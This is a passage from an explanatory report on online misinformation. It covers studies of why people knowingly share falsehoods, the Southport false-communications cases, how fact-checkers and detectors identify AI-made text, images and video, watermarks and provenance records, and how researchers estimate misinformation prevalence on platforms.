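| Confusion | About 33% | People judged the headline true and shared it. |
| Purpose | About 16% | People judged the headline false and shared it anyway. |

The design is clever because participants don't have to admit to bad behaviour in general. But the 16% could be too low. Someone who has just told a researcher that a headline is false may be embarrassed to share it, and the researchers would then count that person as inattentive. The figure could also be too high as a measure of deceit, since people share false headlines to mock them or to warn their friends. Participants were also only saying what they would share, from headlines the researchers had chosen.

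Reminders about accuracy provide another test. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* explains that a reminder should affect people who forgot to consider accuracy, but not those who know that a story is false and want to share it. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined 20 experiments by their own group, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reminders reduced average willingness to share false headlines from 0.341 to 0.309, or about 10%. Willingness to share true headlines barely changed.

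That supports the inattention account, since a reminder contains no information about which headlines are false. The effect is much smaller than the 50% in the earlier experiment, but the two results are compatible because the most common reminder, rating a single unrelated headline at the start, is easy to forget. Still, a participant who shares a false headline after a reminder could be confused, inattentive again or acting on purpose, so the experiments leave it uncertain how much of this sharing is deliberate.

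*Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, a study of Chinese readers published in July 2026, also found evidence for confusion. People were more willing to share the particular false claims they had misjudged as true. The participants had judged the claims before deciding whether to share them, which may have made them pay more attention to accuracy than usual.

For *Who knowingly shares false political information online?* (2023), Littrell, Klofstad and colleagues asked people directly. They surveyed 2,001 American adults in mid-2022, and 14 percent agreed or strongly agreed that they share political information on social media "even though I believe it may be false."

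Despite the paper's title, people can agree with that statement without admitting to a lie, because someone who believes that something *may* be false can still think it is probably true. Littrell and colleagues acknowledge that agreement at best reflects a careless disregard for the truth, as in Frankfurt's account of bullshit, and at worst is an admission of intentional deception, but one question can't distinguish between the two.

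The strongest predictors of agreement were a "need for chaos" and a combined measure of narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism. People who felt that posting gave them power and control were also more likely to agree. Political identity and how partisan people were made no significant difference. If these findings are right, much deliberate sharing comes from people who enjoy trouble, and reminding them about accuracy will do little to stop them.

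Some people who knowingly share falsehoods will deny it in self-reports, which would make the 14% figure too low. Others give outrageous answers for fun. Littrell and colleagues discuss both problems and argue that their results fit earlier research, in which self-reported lying correlated with lying observed in experiments. They also excluded participants who failed attention checks.

Another possible problem is that some people agree with almost anything in a survey. Those who reported sharing false information felt slightly warmer towards Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and both main parties, and considerably warmer towards QAnon and Vladimir Putin. They also reported more volunteering, protesting and political violence. These answers may be accurate, but careless agreement would produce a similar pattern, and it may explain some of the 14% and some of the correlations.

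People cannot report sharing falsehoods that they still believe. *Why do people share political information and misinformation online* (Perach et al., 2023) cites a 2016 survey suggesting that 23% of Americans had shared a false political story, knowingly or not. Respondents could count only the stories they knew were false by the time they answered. Some misinformation researchers have admitted in Scientific American that they too had shared inaccurate content without thinking.

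The 14% in the survey is a share of people, and the 16% in the experiment is a share of decisions to pass on false headlines, so the two figures don't confirm each other despite being close. The people in the 14% could account for most of the false posts on a platform or very few, depending on how often they post them.

### Two cases after the Southport attack

In July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. The BBC reported that Channel3Now, a website posing as a news outlet, posted a false name for the attacker on X, and that many people repeated it. Viral posts also wrongly claimed that he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. Riots followed in several parts of the country. Police used the new false communications offence against at least two people, with very different results. The offence requires that the sender knew the information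 was false.

Dimitrie Stoica, a 25-year-old from Derby, told 700 followers in a live TikTok video that far-right rioters were chasing him and that he feared for his life. There was no riot in Derby that night. According to the BBC's *TikToker jailed over hoax riot claim*, he told police his comments were a "joke". He then admitted the offence in court, and the magistrates jailed him for three months.

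Bernadette Spofforth, a businesswoman from Chester with more than 50,000 followers, posted the false name and the claim about the boat, adding that if this was true, "all hell is about to break loose". She later deleted the post and apologised. Police arrested her on suspicion of stirring up racial hatred and of false communications, and she says they held her for 36 hours. They never charged her. The BBC's *No charge over spreading of Southport misinformation* (2024) reports that Cheshire Police cited "insufficient evidence".

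The police didn't say what the evidence was insufficient to prove. In *FSU member Bernadette Spofforth has case dropped after arrest*, Attenborough (2024) argues that prosecutors would have struggled to show that she knew the claim was false. Attenborough was writing for the campaign group that had offered to defend her, but the argument is good. Spofforth said she had "just copied and pasted a name" and, unusually for her, had not checked the source. If that is true, she was careless, which is not enough for a conviction.

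The clearest difference between the cases is where the information came from. Stoica was describing his own evening, so he must have known whether anyone was chasing him. Calling it a joke didn't help him on this point, because he could only have been joking if he knew the story was untrue. It might have helped him dispute that he intended to cause harm, but he gave up that argument by pleading guilty. Spofforth was repeating a claim that other people had already posted about a stranger, so she could plausibly have believed it.

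Her words "if this is true" could come from someone who was unsure of the claim, or from someone who knew it was false and wanted cover. The deletion is also ambiguous, because either person might have done it. A prosecutor would have to prove that she knew the claim was false, and neither the wording nor the deletion proves that.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) predicted this difficulty, noting that context can greatly change the meaning of a social media post and that neither the Act nor the CPS's guidelines for prosecutors explain how to prove that the sender knew the post was false. Those guidelines, *Communications Offences*, do tell prosecutors to be clear about their evidence of what the suspect intended and why the intended harm was more than trivial. In deciding whether a prosecution would interfere too much with free expression, prosecutors may also consider whether the suspect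 knowingly joined a barrage of similar messages.

If an offence requires proof that the sender knew a message was false, people who lie about their own experience are easier to convict than people who repeat rumours, whatever the size of their audience. Stoica went to prison with 700 followers, while Spofforth, who had about 70 times as many, was never charged. That is reasonable if the purpose is to punish liars, but such an offence will do little to stop false rumours from spreading.

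### When AI wrote the falsehood

AI makes it easier to produce a false statement that nobody intended. Handling such cases means asking what each person involved was trying to do.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a drug's side effects and gets a false answer. The user wanted the truth, and the company presumably wanted the chatbot to give it. Researchers at the University of Oslo say that language models "do not know what's true and what's not". Whether or not that is right, the false answer is an honest error on the part of the user and the company. It is no longer an honest error if the company learns that its chatbot regularly gives the same false answer and leaves it alone because the answer is good for business.

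An operator who asks for a lie is much easier to judge. The linguist Chris Cummins, in the University of Edinburgh's *Navigating misinformation*, imagines telling ChatGPT that he wants people not to vote for Joe Biden and asking for the most effective lie. Such a request is excellent evidence of intent because it records the plan in writing, much like an internal document, and the AI company may still have a copy. The person may have had an innocent reason, such as testing the model's safeguards, writing a novel or preparing a lesson, but investigators can often rule these out by checking whether the lie later appeared online as fact.

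Cummins worries less about deliberate lies than about plausible errors, because people can check a lie against the facts. Such checks can expose crude lies, but a skilled deceiver could instead ask for a misleading selection of true statements. They also do not show whether someone asked for a falsehood or received it without asking.

A user who believes false content and reposts it is spreading misinformation, even if the operator who made it was spreading disinformation. Someone who asks a chatbot an honest question and posts its false answer hasn't deliberately deceived anyone either. Whether they made an honest error depends on how hard they tried to get it right. Posting a chatbot's answer about insulin doses without checking it is closer to negligence.

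Intent is harder to judge when an operator asks software only for videos that will attract viewers, and it produces false health claims because they do well. At first, nobody may have intended to mislead anyone. But the operator can watch the videos, read the comments and see the fact-checks. After a few months, it is hard to believe that the operator didn't know about the false claims, and an operator who says they never checked is admitting indifference to the truth. Investigators should therefore find out when the operator learned about the problem, as well as what the first prompt requested.

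### Detecting intent from language

If liars wrote differently from honest people, software could look for intent in the text. The best evidence that they do comes from the articles of Jayson Blair, a New York Times journalist who left the paper after his plagiarism and fabrications came to light. The linguists Jack Grieve and Helena Woodfield compared his real and fake articles and found clear stylistic differences, according to ScienceBlog's *How to spot fake news through journalists’ use of language*. The University of Oslo, whose Fakespeak project looks for such patterns, lists an informal style and present-tense verbs as possible signs.

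Blair's articles are unusually good material because the writer and the newspaper stay the same and the investigators already knew which stories were false. But another liar may have different habits, and plenty of honest people write informally in the present tense. The differences between his true and false articles may also come from the circumstances of his lying. A reporter who never visited a town has fewer details to describe, and so does an honest reporter in a hurry. An investigator therefore can't use the stylistic differences among Blair's articles to determine whether a stranger's Facebook post is a lie.

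Deceivers can now have AI write their posts, which removes many traces of their own style. The Oslo researchers found that AI-written propaganda uses a narrower range of persuasive techniques than human propaganda and often appeals to unnamed "researchers" or "experts". At most, these patterns would help identify AI-written text, not deception, because an honest person who used the same software to tidy up a post might produce the same phrases.

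Krykoniuk, Hopkin-King and Roberts (2026), in *Using LLMs to identify discourse derailment as a potential cue for disinformation*, look at what a comment does to a conversation. Their system searches for *derailment*, where a reply pushes the discussion from one topic to another. It has three steps:

1. A language model reads a comment and writes several replies that would be reasonable.
2. The system compares the real reply with these expected ones.
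3. If the real reply is very different, the system flags it as possible derailment.

In an example from News Arena's *Beat AI disinformation easily now* (2026), one person jokes that Zelenskyy must wonder how many foreign secretaries Britain gets through. Another replies by calling Zelenskyy a "little tyrant" who bans his opposition. The second comment stands out because the model's expected replies are about British politics.

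The researchers tested the idea on comments under BBC News videos on YouTube, after labelling more than 1,600 by hand. The system correctly identified derailing comments about 77% of the time, roughly twice as well as older methods based on the emotional tone of words. This was close to the level of agreement among human annotators. However, the system relied on different cues from those the humans used, which introduced some bias.

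Those results concern derailment, and detecting derailment is only a small part of detecting deceit. Krykoniuk and colleagues say that their method catches benign derailment as well as malicious derailment. People change the subject because they are angry, bored or reminded of something, and the person who called Zelenskyy a tyrant may have meant it. To estimate how often a flagged comment is part of a campaign, researchers would need to know how often ordinary commenters go off topic, which is probably very often.

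The system could still help a moderator choose which of several thousand comments to read first. The moderator would then have to check the account behind the comment about Zelenskyy, including when it was created, what else it has posted and whether other accounts have used the same words.

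## Establishing whether AI made the content

Whether AI made a post is a separate question from whether someone meant to deceive. An account's history may help a moderator judge intent, but it usually won't reveal whether a person or a machine made the post.

| | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-made** | The video of the fake doctor "Isabela Navarro" | An obvious joke, such as a video of talking mice |
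| **Not AI-made** | The composite photograph of John Kerry and Jane Fonda | "Dewey Defeats Truman", an honest error |

AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception. American newspapers often publish AI-written text without disclosing it, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). A reader may mistakenly believe that a person wrote an AI-written weather report, but still learn correctly from it that it will rain.

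The EU's duty to label deepfakes depends on whether AI made the content, as does any count of AI-made falsehoods. Knowing the origin can also settle a question of fact. If AI generated an entire video of an explosion, the video is not a recording of a real explosion.

### The evidence fact-checkers use

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has worked with the University of Westminster to record how its staff investigate suspected AI content. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) analyses 112 Full Fact articles from January 2025 to March 2026 that raised the possibility that content was made with AI. The articles covered 66 videos and 46 images, and 71 of these items concerned politics. The study also rates each item's potential for harm.

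| Evidence | Items | Why it may not prove that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Glitches, such as a soldier with three hands | 68 | Clumsy editing can look similar. |
| Details that conflict with verified facts | 63 | A person can get details wrong too. |
| No credible report of the supposed event | 60 | It casts doubt on the event, whatever tool made the picture. |
| Resemblance to earlier fakes | 47 | Someone may have copied the style with other tools. |
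| Watermarks and written disclaimers | 36 | AI may have altered only part of a genuine picture. |
| Statements from the people or companies concerned | 32 | They may know only that the content is false. |
| Expert analysis | 19 | Experts may be unable to reach a conclusion. |
| The account's track record | 18 | It is only indirect evidence about a new post. |
| The account's admission that it used AI | 11 | This is usually good evidence, but few accounts admit it. |

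Items had about three kinds of evidence on average. Much of this evidence shows that content is false without showing how it was made. For example, Cadbury's denial that it sold an "Eid egg" was good reason to think the product was invented, but a person could have invented it with ordinary editing software and without AI.

Fact-checkers were often unsure whether AI was involved in the 112 cases that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied. They were unequivocal that it was in 33 cases and "almost certain", or nearly so, in another 13. In the other 66 they used weaker words, such as "likely" or "possible", or didn't assess the question directly. The researchers inferred these levels of certainty from the wording of the articles, so the levels are not measured probabilities. Still, the study's title uses the phrase "AI-generated", which expresses more certainty than most of the fact-checks did.

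It is especially hard to tell whether AI made a voice recording. In many of the videos, a voice that sounded like Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, announced invented charges or restrictions. A skilled impersonator could have produced some of these recordings, and a fact-checker can't always find a glitch that rules this out.

Tracing the original can be much more conclusive. A deepfake that changes a politician's lips and words usually starts from a real speech, which a fact-checker can find and compare with the fake. An earlier copy can also disprove a caption, whether or not AI made the picture. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) describes a clip shared that October as evidence of Ukrainian military losses. The clip was AI-made, but it had also been circulating since 2025, so it could not have shown a new attack even if it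 were real. This method fails when AI generates a scene from nothing, because there is no original to find. Failing to find an original proves little, since a genuine new video has no earlier copy either.

### Text

People are poor at recognising AI-written text. In one study included in the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of the AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of the human-written ones, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

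Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to judge news fragments and found no significant difference between their ratings of human and AI text. About 98% of the fragments were AI-made, so the comparison depends on very few human-written ones. The AI text came from older models, such as GPT-4o.

People may confuse a text's origin with its truth. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised 58.6% of false AI texts as AI-written, but only 44.6% of true ones. They may have taken falsehood as a sign of AI authorship. If so, accuracy would help an AI article pass as human.

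Software now does far better than this on long texts. A detector learns from many examples to tell patterns of wording typical of AI from those typical of people. Pangram, a commercial detector, divides a document into segments, scores each one and combines the scores into a verdict. General-purpose AI models can also detect AI text when given only a written instruction.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested specialized detectors and general models on about 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1, a specialized detector, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model, each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Pangram flagged none and Carbon flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the finding that general models have caught up does not favor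 the company. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was also competitive, and cost $27 per 1,000 documents compared with Pangram's $376.

These results don't apply to most social media posts. The documents averaged 751 words, and a two-sentence post gives a detector much less text to analyze. The false-alarm figures also cover only English.

Mixed authorship is harder to judge. When a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or polished the prose, Claude Fable 5.2, the best model on a smaller sample, classified the prose correctly 81% of the time. AI had edited some of these documents very lightly, changing a median of only 2% of the words in one group. Desai and colleagues count even these as AI prose, whereas Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so part of the disagreement is about what "AI-made" means.

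A detector's false-alarm rate also depends on which verdicts count as alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, so any alarm was almost certainly false. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI", but GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence.

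Detectors can also disagree. In the newspaper study, GPTZero checked 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had classed as AI and 500 that it had classed as human. GPTZero classed 108 of the first group as human and flagged ten of the second as AI. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and gave Pangram an average score of 0.982, GPTZero 0.909 and Originality.ai 0.897. Originality.ai caught more AI text but also flagged more human text. A report that "a detector" found AI is therefore hard to assess unless it names the detector, the version and the threshold.

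### Images and video

How well people identify AI-generated images depends heavily on which images researchers choose. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested 165 people on deliberately difficult images, and they were right 54% of the time. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 1,667 adults were right 85% of the time with clean portraits. Accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties.

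Even the 85% figure is dated. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), the original study of those adults, used images made in July 2025, and generators have improved since. The participants also knew that some of the pictures were fake, while a person scrolling through a feed may never consider that possibility.

Training can help somewhat. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a 30-minute session in 2024 in which an expert showed US government analysts the patterns in 50 AI-generated and seven real images. Their accuracy at telling the two apart rose nine percentage points from 72%. But lessons about visible flaws go out of date as generators stop producing those flaws.

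Viewers may already be unable to tell the best AI-generated videos from real footage. In *DF26* (2026), participants judged 25.2% of the clips from the most convincing generator to be fake, but they also judged 24.0% of real clips to be fake. We would expect such similar rates if they couldn't tell the two apart, so the low detection rate doesn't mean they did worse than guessing.

General-purpose models now do better than people on the portraits. Kim and colleagues gave 19 models the same task, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI images but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI, whereas people misjudged AI images and real photographs about equally often. The models were also inconsistent, changing their answer at least once for about a quarter of the images across six runs, mostly with different practice examples.

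It is much harder to tell whether pictures from social media are AI-made. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, tested six systems on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-made. The three specialised detectors were right 58% to 62% of the time, and the three general models 66% to 70%. The six systems wrongly flagged 15% to 31% of the real images as AI-made.

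The systems also got worse at catching newer AI images. RINE, a specialised detector, caught 75% of those from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. The detection rate of Gemma 3, a general model from Google, fell from 82% to 62%. False alarms stayed fairly stable, so the main problem was that newer generators left fewer of the signs the systems relied on.

The general models in this test were small or are now dated, which probably explains some of the gap between 70% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.8%. Some apparent mistakes may also be errors in the answer key, which came from Community Notes and automated labelling. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels for images.

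Specialised and general systems can make different mistakes. All three specialised detectors missed a clean-looking fake of the pope with a rainbow flag, but the general models identified it as fake, perhaps because the scene was implausible. The specialised detectors caught a fake picture of Joe Biden in a believable setting, which the general models missed.

Casually asking a chatbot is a poor substitute for either. When Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content circulating online, they gave false answers both before and after it had published the facts.

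### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with a low error rate can still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose it catches 95% of AI-made items and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A platform runs it on 10,000 items, of which 2%, or 200, are AI-made. The detector flags 190 of those 200, but it also flags 490 of the other 9,800:

P(AI-made | flagged) = 190 / (190 + 490) ≈ 0.28

Only about 28% of the detector's alarms are correct, because there are 49 human-made items that could trigger a false alarm for every AI-made item.

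The next table applies the same calculation to some measured error rates, first where 2% of items are AI-made and then where 25% are.

| Detector | AI items caught | Others flagged | Alarms that are right at 2% | Alarms that are right at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 5% | 28% | 86% |
| GPT-5-mini, images from X | 55% | 15% | 7% | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, long texts | 97% | 0.01% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
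| Gemini 4 Carbon, with more false alarms | 97% | 0.5% | 80% | 98% |

In the test by Chrysidis and colleagues, half the images were AI-made, and 79% of the images GPT-5-mini flagged as AI-made actually were. If only 2% of the images had been AI-made, the same error rates would make 93% of its flags wrong.

The last row uses a less favourable result for Carbon, which flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human-written. AI may have written some of the flagged articles. But if all the flags were false alarms, Carbon's false-alarm rate would be 0.5%, which is enough to make a fifth of its alarms wrong at the lower base rate.

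The same detector's alarms are therefore more likely to be right on a fact-checker's pile of suspicious videos than on everything a platform hosts. A second check also helps if it makes different mistakes. If a second detector had the same error rates as the first in the example, but its errors were independent, it would confirm about 180 of the 190 correct alarms and 25 of the 490 false ones, so 88% of the remaining alarms would be right.

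### Watermarks and signed records

Another approach is to mark content when an AI tool makes it, so that nobody has to guess its origin later. Google's SynthID gives images and videos an invisible watermark that matching software can recognise. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues consider watermarks the strongest evidence in their dataset. Of the 36 items in the watermark category, 18 had a mark from Google's Gemini, and in 13 of those only SynthID could reveal it.

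Finding a SynthID watermark is much more informative than failing to find one, because many fakes come from tools that don't use SynthID, although OpenAI began a similar programme in 2026. Google has also given its advanced detection software only to some fact-checkers and researchers. Visible marks, such as the logo that OpenAI's Sora puts on its videos, are easier to check, but anyone can crop them out or add them to real footage.

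A watermark also doesn't show whether the event in an image happened. In January 2026, a retired US general shared an AI-altered image of the shooting of the protester Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. The shooting was real, so proving that AI had altered the image would not show that the event was fake.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) sets a standard for "Content Credentials", which are signed provenance records attached to a file. If a photographer uses AI to clean up a background, the record can show when and where the camera took the picture and what the software changed. Other software can check the digital signature to see whether anyone has tampered with the record.

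A provenance record is attached to the image file, not part of the picture itself, so a screenshot doesn't include it. Most people don't know that such records exist. A missing record is therefore no reason for suspicion, and even a valid one can't show that the scene in front of the camera was genuine. Loth and colleagues want platforms to rely on provenance because users can't detect AI text. That would help honest publishers prove where their material came from, but a deceiver can leave the record out.

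### What counts of AI-made falsehoods show

Science Feedback asked its fact-checkers to look for AI-generated images and video in the posts they had labelled as mis/disinformation. The fact-checkers found such material in 24% of the labelled posts on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X, 2.6% on Instagram and none on LinkedIn.

The fact-checkers judged by eye and did not try to identify AI-written text. They would count a false post written by ChatGPT as not AI-made unless it also had an AI image or video, which lowers the figures for platforms with a lot of text. Fake videos that fooled them would lower the figures for every platform, but real footage they mistook for AI would raise them.

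Across the six platforms, only 16.5% of the AI-made items had a visible label from the platform or the creator. Science Feedback also gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube. These are probably the labelled items on each platform as a share of all the AI-made items, since they add up to about 16.5%. Science Feedback describes them as the labelling rate on each platform, but an overall rate can't be higher than every rate that goes into it.

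Platforms also differ in where they put labels. TikTok displays them on the video itself, while YouTube puts them in the description and Meta in a menu that users have to open. X and LinkedIn have no clear general requirement to label AI content.

Community Notes on X provide a much larger collection of misleading images and videos. Chrysidis and colleagues assembled more than 150,000 posts with notes from January 2021 to January 2026 into a dataset called CONVEX and sorted them by what was wrong with the image or video.

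| Type | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Real, but presented in a misleading context | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-made | 16.3% | 12.8% |

Real material with a misleading caption was by far the most common type. The totals include years when few people could use good AI generators, and the number of AI-made items rose steadily, so AI's share is probably higher now.

X users decide which posts receive notes, which can distort the shares. AI-made images were about 1.6 times as common among the posts with the most engagement as in the dataset as a whole. If users mostly write notes on popular posts, the dataset will contain too many AI images. The dataset also leaves out posts that their authors or X removed.

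Confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of Full Fact's fact-checks in the 15 months of the Westminster study, compared with 8% a year earlier. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* reports that staff suspected AI-made content in four checks published in November 2024 and in at least 27 published in October 2025.

Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) describes nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checks as "AI-generated false content". If this is the same 24%, the description is too strong, because the figure includes cases where AI was only suspected. If the 112 items are the ones behind the 24%, the unequivocal cases would make up only about 7% of all checks, or 10% including the "almost certain" ones.

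Fact-checkers' choice of cases distorts such shares further. Full Fact prefers claims that are widely shared, potentially harmful or useful for teaching people about a common trick, and it often drops inconclusive investigations. Suppose AI made 100 of 1,000 false posts, and fact-checkers publish checks on 20% of the AI-made posts, because these are topical and easy to disprove, and on 5% of the others. AI-made posts will then account for 20 of the 65 published checks, or 31%, though they are only 10% of the false posts.

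Published checks can also understate AI's share of false posts, since a fake without a glitch or watermark may never be the subject of one. If editors became more interested in AI from one year to the next, its share of checks would rise even if the false posts had not changed. But that is unlikely to explain the whole increase at Full Fact, because AI-made items also became more common in Community Notes, where different people choose the posts.

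## Estimating how much people see

Fact-checkers choose which claims to check, so a count of their articles can't measure how much false content people come across. Estimating that requires defining a body of content, such as everything people viewed on TikTok in October, and finding what share of it is mis/disinformation, known as the *prevalence*.

Published estimates range from 0.1% of what Americans read and watch to 25% of posts on TikTok. Much of the gap comes from choices about what to count.

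### How one platform can produce seven figures

Every figure in the table describes the same day on a small hypothetical platform with 1,000 users, each of whom views 100 posts a day. A tenth of those 100,000 views, or 10,000, go to posts about public affairs, and a quarter of those, or 2,500, go to misleading posts. For simplicity, nothing else on the platform is misleading.

| What someone might report | Figure |
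|---|---|
| Misleading share of all views | 2.5% |
| Misleading share of public-affairs views | 25% |
| Misleading share of public-affairs posts, if 40 of the 400 posts are misleading | 10% |
| Misleading share of likes, comments and shares on public-affairs posts, if misleading posts attract twice as many per view | 40% |
| Misleading posts the average user sees | 2.5 a day |
| Misleading posts each of the 100 heaviest viewers sees, if they account for 80% of the views | 20 a day |
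| Misleading posts each of the other 900 users sees | About 0.6 a day |

Misleading posts account for 2.5% of all views on the platform, and 25% when sport, music and holiday photographs are left out. The higher figure is useful for judging how reliable the platform is as a source on vaccines or Ukraine.

Audience totals are much harder to interpret without a figure for everything else people saw. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on false and extremist content, gives the example of posts by Russian trolls before the 2016 US election. The posts reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, but made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. The 0.1% estimate, also from this review, is the share of fake news websites in Americans' whole media diet, including television. In another study cited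 in the review, untrustworthy sites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news websites around the 2016 election.

Counting posts gives a different answer from counting views because most posts have few viewers. Of the roughly 3.3 million posts that the European SIMODS project collected in October 2025, 44% came from X, but these received only 4% of the views. YouTube supplied less than 2% of the posts but a quarter of the views. A count of posts would therefore reflect what people write on X much more than what Europeans watch.

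Outsiders can find likes and shares more easily than views, but people react publicly to only an unrepresentative part of what they see. Budak and colleagues cite a US study of Facebook links in which fake news sites received 7.0% of the clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, compared with 2.5% of clicks in representative data.

Averages can also mislead. On Twitter during the 2016 campaign, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites, so the typical user saw far fewer of these links than the average.

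### The second SIMODS measurement

SIMODS tries to estimate what share of the views on contested public issues goes to mis/disinformation. For its second measurement, the team led by Science Feedback took these steps:

1. Fact-checkers chose about 100 search terms per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half were neutral, such as "Zelensky". The others were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of misleading claims, such as "climate scam".
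2. The team collected posts containing these terms from five platforms. LinkedIn supplied a random sample of its public posts instead. The total came to about 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views.
3. A language model removed irrelevant posts, such as celebrity gossip, from a random subset of the collection.
4. The team drew an *exposure-weighted sample* of 500 posts per platform and country, in which a post's chance of selection is proportional to its views. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be in the sample as one with 10,000.
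5. Fact-checkers labelled the posts, and the team calculated prevalence:

Prevalence = *M* / (*M* + *C* + *U*) × 100

Here *M* is the number of posts labelled mis/disinformation, *C* the number labelled credible and *U* the number of unverifiable posts, which are mostly opinion. The numerator and denominator both exclude borderline and abusive posts. A second measure, of what Science Feedback calls "problematic" content, adds them to both.

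| Platform | Mis/disinformation, spring 2025 | Mis/disinformation, October 2025 (95% interval) | "Problematic" content, October 2025 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | About 20% | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) | 43.2% (40.6–45.9) |
| Facebook | About 13% | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) | 33.6% (31.5–35.9) |
| YouTube | About 8% | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) | 27.0% (24.9–29.2) |
| X | About 11% | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 31.8% (29.7–33.9) |
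| Instagram | About 8% | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) | 16.2% (14.4–17.9) |
| LinkedIn | About 2% | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) | 4.1% (3.1–5.2) |

The 43% figure for TikTok includes borderline and abusive posts as well as mis/disinformation. The published percentages imply that, of the posts with one of the five main labels, about 19% were mis/disinformation, 20% were borderline and 4% were abusive. The 19% is lower than the headline 25% only because its denominator includes borderline and abusive posts.

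Health was the most common subject of mis/disinformation across all six platforms, at 43%, followed by the war in Ukraine, at about 23%. On Instagram, health's share was about 80%.

The choice of search terms probably makes these figures higher than the prevalence in public affairs generally. The fact-checkers dropped an ambiguous or misinformation-related term if a trial search found no viral misleading post among the first 20 results. That makes sense for a project about risk, but it skews the collection toward subjects on which misleading posts spread widely. A search for news about road repairs, for example, would presumably find fewer misleading posts.

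LinkedIn's sample didn't depend on these terms, so its 1% isn't strictly comparable with the other figures. The difference in method may explain part of the 25-fold gap between LinkedIn and TikTok, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

The spring figures come from Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, which covers 17 March to 13 April 2025. Only the figures for TikTok and YouTube rose noticeably between the two waves. These were also the only two platforms that gave the researchers access to their APIs (tools for requesting data automatically) in time for the second wave but not the first. The increases may be real, but some of the difference could come from the researchers finding different videos.

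Science Feedback argues that the similar results in the two waves confirm that its method is sound. The similarity does show that the results aren't random noise, but the team used the same approach to search terms both times, and a biased set of terms would give similar results twice.

### Sampling error and the choice of search terms

Suppose fact-checkers find that 100 of 500 posts are mis/disinformation. The estimate is 20%, but another 500 posts would have given a slightly different one. Amarasinghe and colleagues calculate the likely range with the Wilson interval:

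[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of posts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 500, the middle of the interval is 20.2% and the margin is 3.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 16.7% to 23.7%. Halving the margin would take about 2,000 posts.

This interval covers only the luck of the draw. It assumes that the researchers are sampling from the right collection, and with different search terms they would have had a different collection. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated how much this matters in the first wave:

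1. They drew a new list of search terms at random from the old one, so that some terms appeared several times and others not at all.
2. They gathered the posts that those terms had found and drew a random sample of them.
3. They redrew some of the labels to allow for mistakes by the first fact-checker.
4. They calculated prevalence, repeated the whole procedure many times and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the results.

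For TikTok, the interval was 17.9–22.6% when it reflected uncertainty from sampling alone. When the researchers also included uncertainty from search terms and labelling, it widened to 14.8–26.9%, about two and a half times as wide. Most of the extra width came from the search terms. For French posts on TikTok, the interval widened from 37.5–48.9% to 21.7–52.1%.

Even the wider intervals are probably too narrow. The procedure can only reshuffle the terms the fact-checkers chose, so it can't show what another team would have found with its own list. Amarasinghe and colleagues also had search-term data only for TikTok, YouTube and X, so they couldn't test how the choice of terms affected the Facebook estimate. That is why Facebook's interval barely widened, and the choice of terms may still have mattered there.

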